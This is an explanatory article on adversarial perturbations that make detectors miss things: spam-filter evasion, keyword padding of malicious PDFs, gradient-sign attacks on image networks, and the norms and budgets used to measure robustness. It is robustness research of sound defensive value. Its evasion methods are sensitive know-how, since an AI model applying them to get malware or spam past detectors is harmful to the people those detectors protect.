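# Adversarial perturbations that turn a correct detection into a false negative, and how they are measured

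## How a small change turns a correct detection into a miss

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a classifier's input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to see. When the classifier's job is to find something, such as a tumour or a malicious file, the most harmful error is usually a false negative, in which the thing is present but the classifier outputs "absent". Computer scientists have studied such changes since 2004, at first in spam filters and, from 2013, mostly in deep neural networks, the many-layered models used in modern image recognition.

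### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a classifier that decides whether one particular thing is present. It computes a score from the input, a number that rises with the evidence for that thing, and compares the score with a threshold that its designers fixed beforehand. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write the score as a function g(x) of the input x and set the threshold at zero. Their detector outputs "legitimate" when g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise.

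Suppose a hospital runs a tumour detector on 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. The detector flags 90 of those 100 (true positives) and misses the other 10 (false negatives). It also flags 18 of the 900 healthy scans (false positives, or false alarms). Recall is the share of tumours the detector finds, here 90 percent, and the false-negative rate is the remaining 10 percent. Both are calculated only from the scans that show a tumour. Accuracy also includes the healthy scans, so although it is 97.2 percent here, it would still be 88.2 percent if the detector missed every tumour.

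Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues ran an ordinary spam filter, with no attacker, on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. When they counted a lost legitimate message as ten times as bad as a missed spam, the filter missed 94 spams and raised two false alarms. At a thousand times as bad, it missed 165 and raised one. A count of misses therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. Biggio and colleagues held that rate at 0.5 percent throughout their tests on malicious files.

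### Why a confident score can lie close to the threshold

Many detectors convert the raw score g into a number between 0 and 1, which users read as confidence. The usual conversion is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5 and a raw score of 4.6 into 0.99. An input with a confidence of 0.99 is far from the threshold in units of score. But an attacker changes the input, not the score, so the difficulty of causing a miss depends on how far the input has to move to cross the threshold.

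The simplest detector shows how loosely confidence is connected to distance from the threshold. Its score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The shortest straight-line distance from x to the threshold is g(x) divided by the length of w. Two such detectors can both give an input a raw score of 4.6, and hence 99 percent confidence. If the first has weights of length 1 and the second has weights of length 100, the input must move 4.6 units to reach the first detector's threshold but only 0.046 units to reach the second's. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the threshold and every decision unchanged, yet it raises the confidence for an input with a raw score of 1 from 73 percent to more than 99.99 percent.

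A toy network in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the same point with a hidden layer added. A change of 0.5 to its inputs takes the output probability from 0.2689 to 0.8176. Run backwards, this is a detection at 82 percent that becomes a miss. (Half a unit is hardly faint beside inputs of 1.5. The example shows the mechanism and no more.)

Dalvi and colleagues treated a filter's confidence and the cost of evading it as separate quantities. They defined a message's gap as the amount by which its score, the log odds that it is spam, exceeds the threshold. Each change, such as adding a certain word, has a cost to the spammer and lowers the score by a known amount. The spammer must find the lowest-cost set of changes whose reductions add up to the gap. A large gap protects the filter only if no low-cost change lowers the score much, and that depends on the filter's weights, which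 cannot be inferred from a confidence figure.

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu took one short spam message to which the filter SpamBayes gave a spam probability of 1.0, the highest possible, and made 1,000 copies, each padded with 100 common English words. SpamBayes passed 943 of the copies as legitimate and marked the other 57 "unsure". A second filter, CRM114, missed none of the padded copies in any of their tests. One message and two filters are weak evidence for a general claim about spam, but they show that a filter's full confidence in a detection doesn't guarantee that only a large change to the message will cause a miss.

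### Perturbations, gradients and noise

The perturbation, δ, is the change that an attacker adds to an input x, value by value, so that the detector receives x + δ instead. In a photograph, the values are the brightness levels of the pixels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier errs while the true answer stays the same. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition, requiring x + δ to be a legal input whose predicted class differs from the true label of x.

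The requirement that the true answer stay the same is harder to meet than it looks. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. In one version of the attack, the altered digit looked only slightly like a 7. Another version also pulled the image towards known examples of 7, and the result looked so much like a mixture of the two digits that labelling it a 7 may not be an error. For spam and malicious files, the changed email must still sell the product and the changed file must still do its damage, but the changes can be visible.

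To find a good δ, an attacker usually uses the gradient, a list of numbers giving the rate at which the score rises as each input value rises. Together, the numbers give the direction of input change that raises the score fastest, so an attacker who wants a miss moves the input in the opposite direction. The procedure of Biggio and colleagues computes the gradient at the current input, takes a small step against it, pulls the input back if it is further from the original than the test allows, and repeats until the score stops falling. They continue past the threshold towards a confident miss because a designer could detect an input that scores just below the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly.

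A gradient describes the score only near the current input, which can mislead the tester. In the same experiments, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls after a few steps. Once they added the pull towards legitimate examples, the search escaped these regions and reached the threshold, so the networks failed too.

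Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on small networks that read handwritten digits. For one network, perturbations with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, caused errors on every image. Random noise five times as large caused errors on 5 percent. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, about half of the answers were still correct. Random changes to many pixels raise the score in some places and lower it in others, so their effects largely cancel, whereas the changes in an adversarial perturbation all push the score the same way. A detector can therefore pass a test with noisy inputs and still be easily fooled by adversarial ones. Training on noise does not help much either. *Explaining and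 Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) found that a digit network got 89.4 percent of adversarial examples wrong after ordinary training, and 86.2 or 90.4 percent wrong after training with random noise, depending on the kind of noise.

An untargeted perturbation only has to make the classifier wrong, while a targeted one has to produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. The distinction matters a good deal with a thousand classes, but it disappears for a detector with two outputs, because "absent" is the only wrong answer when the thing is present. The terminology varies. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls these generic and specific errors, and keeps "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users.

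### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and so can compute its gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on the target model.

Biggio and Roli treat the white-box case as the worst case, which shows how far performance can fall. They also object that "black-box" exaggerates the attacker's ignorance, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on.

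Perturbations made to fool one network can also fool another, but less often. Szegedy and colleagues trained digit networks on two halves of a dataset that shared no images. Perturbations that fooled the first network every time raised the error rate of a network trained on the other half from 2.1 percent on clean images to 5.9 percent. When they enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43 percent, while random noise of that size produced 2.7 percent. An attacker without access to the target model must therefore make a larger change or accept a lower success rate, to a degree that depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target.

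### From spam filters to the panda, 2004 to 2014

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when the work concerned spam that filters missed, and call it a misconception that it began with deep networks. At a spam conference that year, Wittel and Wu recount, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to find the words that would get a spam message past a particular filter. Dalvi and colleagues published their analysis the same year. They let a simulated spammer with full knowledge of the filter add as many as 20 words to each message. Misses rose from 94 to 481, which was every spam message in the collection, so recall fell from about 80 percent to zero. The number of false alarms did not change. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408. A filter rebuilt to expect the word-adding attack missed 93, one fewer than the original missed without an attack, but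 Dalvi and colleagues had given it the spammer's costs and strategy, which no real filter would have. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon objected to the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, and studied what an attacker must learn about a classifier to evade it.

These filters were linear, meaning each word raised or lowered the score by a fixed amount. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues extended evasion to classifiers with curved boundaries, again counting misses. Their detectors separated malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. Because deleting content tends to break a PDF, the simulated attacker could only add content. Between 5 and 10 additions were enough to get malicious files past the linear detector almost every time. An attacker who had no copy of the detector, and instead trained a substitute on 100 files the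 detector had labelled, did only slightly worse.

Szegedy and colleagues brought the problem to deep networks at the end of 2013 and gave adversarial examples their name. Their method searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network output a chosen label, and it succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, a car detector they had built on top of a large network recognised a set of randomly chosen car pictures, then failed to recognise the same pictures after changes that are hard to see. Those are misses in the strict sense, but the demonstration consists of example pictures and gives no miss rate. In a better-known demonstration of targeted confusion between classes, they altered assorted photographs so that AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into a thousand classes, labelled all of them "ostrich".

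The picture that made the subject famous is also one of confusion. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a method that needs a single gradient computation:

δ = ε · sign(∇J)

Here J measures how wrong the network's output is for the correct label, which training aims to reduce, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε. They applied it to a photograph of a panda and to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists, reprints the original figure, which shows "panda" at 57.7 percent confidence before the change and "gibbon" at 99.3 percent after it. The formula pushes the input away from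 the correct label but does not target "gibbon" or any other wrong label.

The network was only moderately confident, at 57.7 percent, when it correctly classified the panda image, although the example is often cited as a confident detection reversed by a tiny change. Its confidence in the wrong answer, "gibbon", is more striking. Whether the error counts as a miss depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect. It would be a miss for a panda detector but not for an animal detector, because a gibbon is also an animal.

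## Measuring the size of a perturbation

The 0.007 in the panda example is the change to each value in the image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, has 150,528 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Changes of 0.007 to all of them add up to about 1,054, while the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one is about 2.7. All three figures measure the same perturbation, but each uses a different norm, a rule that turns the list of changes, δ, into a single number. A test sets a budget, ε, which is the largest value of the chosen norm that an attacker may reach.

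### Four norms and what they permit

For a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the four norms in common use are:

- L0 = the number of entries that are not zero
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L1 and L2 are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of the formula Lp = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 is called a norm but is not truly one, because doubling every change doubles L1, L2 and L∞ but does not change L0.

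An L0 budget lets the attacker change a few values by any amount. An L1 budget limits the total change, which the attacker may concentrate or spread out. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The formula squares each change, so one large change uses more of the budget than many small ones with the same total. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every value, but each only slightly.

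The best single step against a score whose gradient the attacker knows depends on the norm (Croce and Hein, 2021, *Mind the Box*). Under L∞, the step moves every input value by the full ε. Under L2, it moves each value in proportion to its entry in the gradient. Under L1, it moves only the value with the largest gradient entry, by the full ε.

That last step is usually impossible in an image, where every value must stay between 0 and 1. With an L1 budget of 12, the formula would change a single value by 12, when it can change by at most 1. Croce and Hein worked out the best step that respects the range. The attacker pushes the value with the largest gradient entry to its limit, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. A value picked at random can move by 0.5 on average in the required direction, so the step changes roughly 2ε values, or about 24 for a budget of 12. Earlier L1 attacks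 handled the range only approximately and could not reach some permitted perturbations, so their users overestimated how well models withstood L1 changes.

### Two perturbations of the same L2 size

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels can be stored as 3,072 values between 0 and 1. One perturbation might change every value by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Another might turn a single black pixel white, which changes three values from 0 to 1.

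| Measure | Every value changed by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (values) | 3,072 | 3 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The two perturbations differ by less than one percent in L2 size, although the first is a faint change over the whole picture and the second is a white dot. The values in the first column are close to those of a real attack. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli altered an image of this size with the gradient-sign method used on the panda, and in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* they report L∞ 0.03, L2 1.66 and L1 91.9.

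### Converting between norms

Two chains of inequalities link the norms. For a perturbation that changes k values:

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1

L1 ≤ √k · L2 ≤ k · L∞

The inequalities in the first chain become equalities when only one value changes, and those in the second when all k changes have the same magnitude. Since k can be as large as n, the number of values in the input, the gap between the norms widens with the size of the input. √n is about 55 for an input of 3,072 values and about 388 for one of 150,528.

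These factors determine how far a result in one norm carries over to another. Suppose a detector still finds the object in a 32 × 32 image under every perturbation with an L2 size of up to 1.74. Then it also finds the object under every perturbation with an L∞ size of up to 8/255, because none of those has an L2 size above 1.74. In the other direction, if the detector finds the object under every L∞ perturbation of up to 8/255, the inequalities guarantee detection only for L2 perturbations of up to 0.031, because an L2 perturbation can be concentrated in a single value.

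Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker who wants to refute a claim of robustness must use the norm and budget of that claim. In their example, a defence's designers claim that it withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5. An adversarial example with an L∞ size below 0.1 is useful to know about but does not refute this claim, because on a 32 × 32 colour image such a perturbation can have an L2 size of up to 5.5.

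### The usual budgets

Most tests use the photograph collections CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in a thousand classes. Scionis and colleagues use the following reference budgets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Collection | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

On CIFAR-10, the L1 budget is enough to turn four black pixels white, or to change 3,060 of the 3,072 values by one brightness step. The L2 budget is too small to turn even one black pixel white, and spread evenly it changes each value by 2.3 steps. The L∞ budget allows every value to change by up to eight steps. The three budgets are therefore not equivalent. The uniform perturbation in the worked example is exactly at the L∞ limit, but it is more than three times the L2 budget and eight times the L1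 budget. The white dot is well within the L1 budget but exceeds the other two.

A perturbation budget is supposed to be small enough that the true class cannot change, but the early papers did little to establish this. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Szegedy and colleagues measured L2 size and judged their perturbations to be small, but derived no limit below which the true class cannot change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an L∞ change smaller than the precision of the pixels cannot alter what the picture shows. That argument covers only changes below 1/255, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255.

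The larger figures are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers, took 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 from earlier work, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same throughout the permitted set. For ImageNet they use an L∞ budget of 4/255. Croce and Hein describe 0.5 and 8/255 as standard and base their L1 budget of 12 on Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, who trained a single CIFAR-10 classifier against L∞, L2 and L1 changes of 0.03, 0.5 and 12. Other L1 budgets are in circulation. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) lists models trained at 2000/255, which is about 7.8. For small grey images of handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues used 0.3, 2.0 and 10, so their L∞ budget there was ten times the one for photographs. (A digit is almost pure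 black and white, and stays legible under a good deal of grey.)

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that 8/255 is unrealistically strong. They found that even simple programs for spotting tampered images catch nearly all images altered at that budget by AutoAttack, the set of attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to spot. This is a good reason to doubt that a careful attacker would choose such a perturbation, but it does not show that the perturbation breaks the budget's condition that the true label stay the same. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify the norm and the budget for each task. Few do, although Scionis and colleagues found that changing ε changes nearly every model's rank.

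### Errors in reported sizes

The most common source of error is the scale of the pixel values. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most models rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoBIC* that some models instead use −1 to 1 or −3 to 3, and that most papers measure the perturbation after rescaling. A change of eight brightness steps is then 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale and 0.19 on the −3 to 3 scale. The uniform perturbation in the worked example has an L2 size of 1.74 on the 0 to 1 scale and 443 on the 0 to 255 scale, so an L2 size can't be interpreted without its scale. Of the four measures, only L0 is unaffected by rescaling.

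Maho and colleagues also object that most attacks output fractional pixel values and ignore rounding. A real attacker has to supply an image, and saving it in the ordinary format rounds each pixel value to a whole number, so a change of 0.4 disappears. They therefore measure the perturbation after rounding, because an attack that relies on such small changes may fail once the image is saved.

L0 is also ambiguous, because it can count either altered pixels or altered channel values. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses an L0 limit to restrict the number of perturbed pixels. The white dot has size 1 by that count and size 3 if channel values are counted instead. Puccetti and colleagues define L0 as the number of altered pixels but report 3,072 for images that have only 1,024 pixels, so their figures must count values.

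Their table also shows how fragile L0 is. One of the images comes from JSMA, an attack that finds the most influential values and changes those. Its total change (L1) is only 3.0, but its L0 is again 3,072, presumably because some processing step changed every value slightly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, use a less fragile count that they call effective support, the square of L1 divided by the square of L2. If k values change equally and the rest not at all, effective support is exactly k, and tiny changes elsewhere hardly affect it. Effective support is about 49 for the JSMA image, which has an L2 of 0.43, and about 3,065 for the gradient-sign image.

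L1 and L2 sizes can't be compared directly across resolutions because both norms grow with the number of values in the image. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 image. If every value changes by 8/255 in both, L∞ is the same, but L2 is seven times as large in the bigger image and L1 is 49 times as large. Scaled by these factors, the CIFAR-10 budgets would become 3.5 for L2 and 588 for L1. The conventional ImageNet budget for L2 is close to that, at 3.0, but the L1 budget is 40, which is far tighter per value. Croce and colleagues apply one L∞ budget to all ImageNet models, whatever their input size, reasoning that L∞ limits each value separately.

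L2 can be corrected simply by dividing it by √n, which gives the root-mean-square change. If every value changes by the same amount, the root-mean-square change equals that amount. Maho and colleagues report this figure on the 0–255 scale, and Szegedy and colleagues also divided by √n in earlier work. Engineers often convert it into decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 48.13 − 20·log₁₀(d), where d is the root-mean-square change. Both perturbations in the worked example have a ratio of about 30 decibels. The conversion changes the units of L2 but adds no information about where the changes are.

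### Values of p between 1 and 2

The Lp formula also allows values of p other than 1, 2 and infinity. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p from 1 to 2. They wanted perturbations that are both sparse, with most of the change in few values, and smooth, with neighbouring values changing by similar amounts, because earlier work had linked both properties to changes that are hard to see.

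They attacked nine image classifiers on four collections of images, including one of German traffic signs. Five of the classifiers were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and four were transformers, which divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another. To make the attacks comparable, Duhme and colleagues set the budget separately for each p so that every attack cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal level. They then scored the perturbations on two measures of sparsity and three of smoothness. One of the sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, is

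(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

It is 0 when all changes are equal and 1 when only one value changes. The uniform perturbation in the worked example scores 0 and the white dot 0.99. The smoothness measures mostly reflect how little blurring changes a perturbation. Duhme and colleagues rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1, then looked for the p that maximized the lowest of the five.

The best trade-off was at p between 1.3 and 1.5. Convolutional networks clustered tightly around 1.3, while transformers varied more and mostly fell between 1.4 and 1.5. Smoothness stopped improving at about 1.4, and sparsity fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. Surprisingly, sparsity peaked near 1.3 and not at 1, although L1 is usually expected to produce sparse solutions. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to using a different attack algorithm at p = 1, so the comparison at that end of the range is partly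 between algorithms. The optimum also depends on how they rescaled and combined the five scores. Their result is a good reason to question defaulting to L1 or L2, but a weaker reason to adopt 1.3 as a new standard, particularly because no human observers judged the images.

### How concentrated L1 attacks need to be

Shirian and colleagues varied the shape of the perturbation within a fixed L1 budget by capping the change to any single value. They lowered the cap from 1 (no restriction) to 2/255. They tested ordinary models in 18 settings, combining three L1 attacks with six pairs of model and image dataset. For each setting, they recorded the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95 percent of its uncapped success rate.

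A cap of 32/255 or lower on the largest single change was enough in all 18 settings. At the recorded caps, the median attack kept 97 percent of its success, the median reduction in the largest single change was 80 percent, and effective support nearly tripled. In one ImageNet setting, a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89 to 85 percent. To rule out that capped attacks merely used less of the budget, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on the same images with the same total change. With the cap, the typical largest change was 0.016 instead of 0.457, and the effective support was 1,770 values instead of 215. A successful L1 attack can therefore be a faint change over many values, much like an L∞ attack, even though the L1 budget also allows large changes to a few values.

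The attack has to apply the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues trimmed the largest changes only after an attack had finished, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 47 percent for one method and 4 percent for another. When they applied the cap during the search, both methods reached about 92 percent.

Two findings limit the result. First, models trained to resist perturbations behaved much less uniformly, and against one type of transformer the strongest attack needed the full uncapped range to keep 95 percent of its success. Second, in one ImageNet setting the success rate rose from 63.5 percent without a cap to 78.75 percent with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many that would have worked. The percentages describe particular search programs with limited computing time, and the best possible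 uncapped attack may do better than the baseline that Shirian and colleagues used.

### Measures that are not norms

All the norms ignore position. Shuffle the entries of δ among the pixels and every norm stays the same, although the altered picture may look quite different. Measures from image processing try to take the arrangement into account. Structural similarity compares two images patch by patch. An earlier version, which Puccetti and colleagues use, multiplies two fractions:

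[2mm′ / (m² + m′²)] × [2c / (v + v′)]

m and m′ are the average brightness of the patch before and after the change, v and v′ are the variances, and c is the covariance, which is high when the light and dark parts of the two patches coincide. Identical patches score 1. Structural similarity adds a small constant to the top and bottom of each fraction to keep the result stable in very dark or very uniform patches.

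In a nearly plain patch with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.03, brightening every value by 8/255 leaves the pattern intact and gives a score of 0.998. Raising half the values by 8/255 and lowering the other half by the same amount, with no relation to the existing pattern, gives a score of about 0.65. The two perturbations have identical L0, L1, L2 and L∞ sizes.

A learned perceptual distance replaces the formula with a neural network. The best known, LPIPS, feeds both images through a network trained on photographs and compares the numbers in its intermediate layers, using weights that the designers of LPIPS fitted to people's judgements of similarity. In an ImageNet setting of Shirian and colleagues, a cap of 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS distance by 68 percent. They describe this only as a lower measured distance and do not claim that people could not see the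 change. Because a learned distance is itself computed by a neural network, an attacker might find perturbations whose distance it understates.

Better measures of size do not predict a perturbation's effect. Puccetti and colleagues ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images, against two classifiers, and measured each altered image with the four norms and eight measures of image quality. They hoped to sort the attacks into families so that a tester could try one from each, but only a few attacks with very similar mathematics grouped together. They concluded that leaving attacks out of a test undermines its result.

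The Wasserstein distance between two images with the same total brightness is based on moving brightness between pixels to turn one image into the other. Each amount moved is multiplied by the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of these products. Suppose a white pixel on a black background moves one place to the right. Six color values change by 1, so L1 is 6 and L2 is 2.45, and both would be the same if the pixel moved twenty places. The Wasserstein distance is 3 for a move of one place, because three units of brightness travel one pixel each, and 60 for a move of twenty.

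The natural units for rotations and shifts are degrees and pixels, and norms are nearly useless for measuring them. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1. On a 32 × 32 colour image, that shift has an L2 size of 55 and an L1 size of 3,072, the largest possible, although the picture looks almost the same. Carlini and colleagues recommend adding rotations and shifts to any test of a defence that its designers present as general.

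Other distortions have their own strength settings. *MultiRobustBench* covers nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths each, including elastic warping and changes made through JPEG compression. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested simulated snow and found that light snowfall with adversarially chosen flakes exposed more errors than heavy random snowfall. A given strength of snow has no equivalent in degrees of rotation or in L2, so these strengths can be compared only within one type of distortion.

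For files and text, the usual measure is the number of edits, such as words added to a spam message or keywords added to a PDF. A common general measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, counted in characters or words. If a detector's inputs are all yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain word occurs, L0 and L1 both equal the number of features changed, while L∞ is 1 for any change. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest L0 for such tasks. They add that the size of the change may not matter for malicious software, as long as the software still works. In text, however, even a small edit can change the true answer, as when deleting "no" from "no tumour seen" reverses it.

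## Theoretical explanations of why small changes are enough

When a detector's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, a short formula gives the smallest perturbation, in any of the norms, that causes a miss. Trained networks are more complicated, and researchers still disagree about why such small changes are enough to cause errors.

### The minimum distance for a linear detector

Take again the detector with score g(x) = w·x + b and a threshold of zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so it causes a miss once w·δ falls below −g(x). With a budget of ε, the best step for each norm lowers the score by ε times a norm of the weights: the L1 norm of w for an L∞ budget, the L2 norm for an L2 budget and the L∞ norm for an L1 budget. Mathematicians call the norm on the weights the dual of the norm on the perturbation. Setting the drop equal to the score gives

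minimum distance = g(x) / (dual norm of w)

Suppose the detector applies 3,072 weights, all of size 0.01 but with mixed signs, to a 32 × 32 colour image of the object, and the image scores 0.5 above the threshold. The L1 norm of the weights is 30.72, so the minimum L∞ distance is 0.5/30.72 = 0.0163, or about 4/255, assuming no value is too close to 0 or 1 to change by that much. Each change lowers the score by only 0.000163, but the 3,072 changes together lower it by 0.5. The minimum distance is 0.90 in L2 and 50 in L1. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1 are therefore too small to cause a miss, but about half the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 is enough.

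If every value changes by the same 0.0163 but the signs are random, the average effect on the score is zero and the standard deviation is 0.01 × 0.0163 × √3,072, or about 0.009. The threshold is 55 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of random trials would produce a miss. The factor of 55 is √n, because the total effect of n coordinated changes grows in proportion to n, while the typical effect of n random changes grows in proportion to √n. Random signs would cause a miss one time in six only if each value changed by 0.90, almost the full range from black to white.

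### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear models. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, an L∞ change of ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n even when ε stays the same. Neural networks are not linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train.

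"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports its linear explanation mainly with the success of the gradient-sign method, which treats the network as linear and takes one step. For a linear classifier the method is exact, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6 to 99 percent. A strongly non-linear model, which responds only to inputs near certain stored points, got 55 percent of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2 percent.

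Linearity would also explain why perturbations transfer between models, since networks that learn the same task may resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image of a digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time.

The εmn argument has a gap because it holds the margin fixed as n grows. If every pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels and each copy keeps the old weight, the weighted sum and the L1 norm of the weights both quadruple. If b also quadruples, the L∞ distance to the threshold stays the same.

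Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. The paper presents an algorithm that finds every border between regions along a straight line. The line from a test image to its gradient-sign version crossed many borders, typically more than a line in a random direction, so the network was not linear between the two images. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested the weaker assumption that the gradient stays roughly constant along the line, but the gradient at the original image was off by more than 250 percent on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the lines crossed up to five times fewer borders. These networks were therefore more linear than ordinary ones, which counts against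 the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

These measurements refute the literal claim, but many small changes can still add up to a large drop in the score, even if its slope keeps changing.

### Errors under random noise

A linear detector's misses under heavy noise reveal its distance from the threshold. Add noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the detector gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the relation

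L2 distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If 1 percent of copies fail at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a 32 × 32 colour image is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. The detector in the worked example would miss 1 percent of copies at σ = 0.39, and the formula then returns its true distance of 0.90. Noise can therefore expose the weakness, but only if it is far larger than the perturbation that worries the tester.

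Ford and colleagues tested the relation between error rates in noise and the distance to the nearest error on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1 percent errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance was close to what the linear formula predicts. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the error rates in noise imply, so a strangely shaped boundary is not needed to explain them.

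An example in the same paper shows the limits of the formula. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the image was classified as "indri", a kind of lemur. The formula estimated the distance to one boundary fairly well but did not reveal a much nearer one. It also does not explain why networks make errors in noise that people do not.

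### High-dimensional geometry

A flat boundary is in one sense the best case because, for a given share of noisy images misclassified, it keeps the errors as far as possible from the median noisy image. This result holds for every classifier and follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much a set grows when it expands by a fixed distance. Similar theorems support a second explanation, in which nearby errors are a consequence of high-dimensional space.

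Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an unambiguous task. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so that the true answer could not change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

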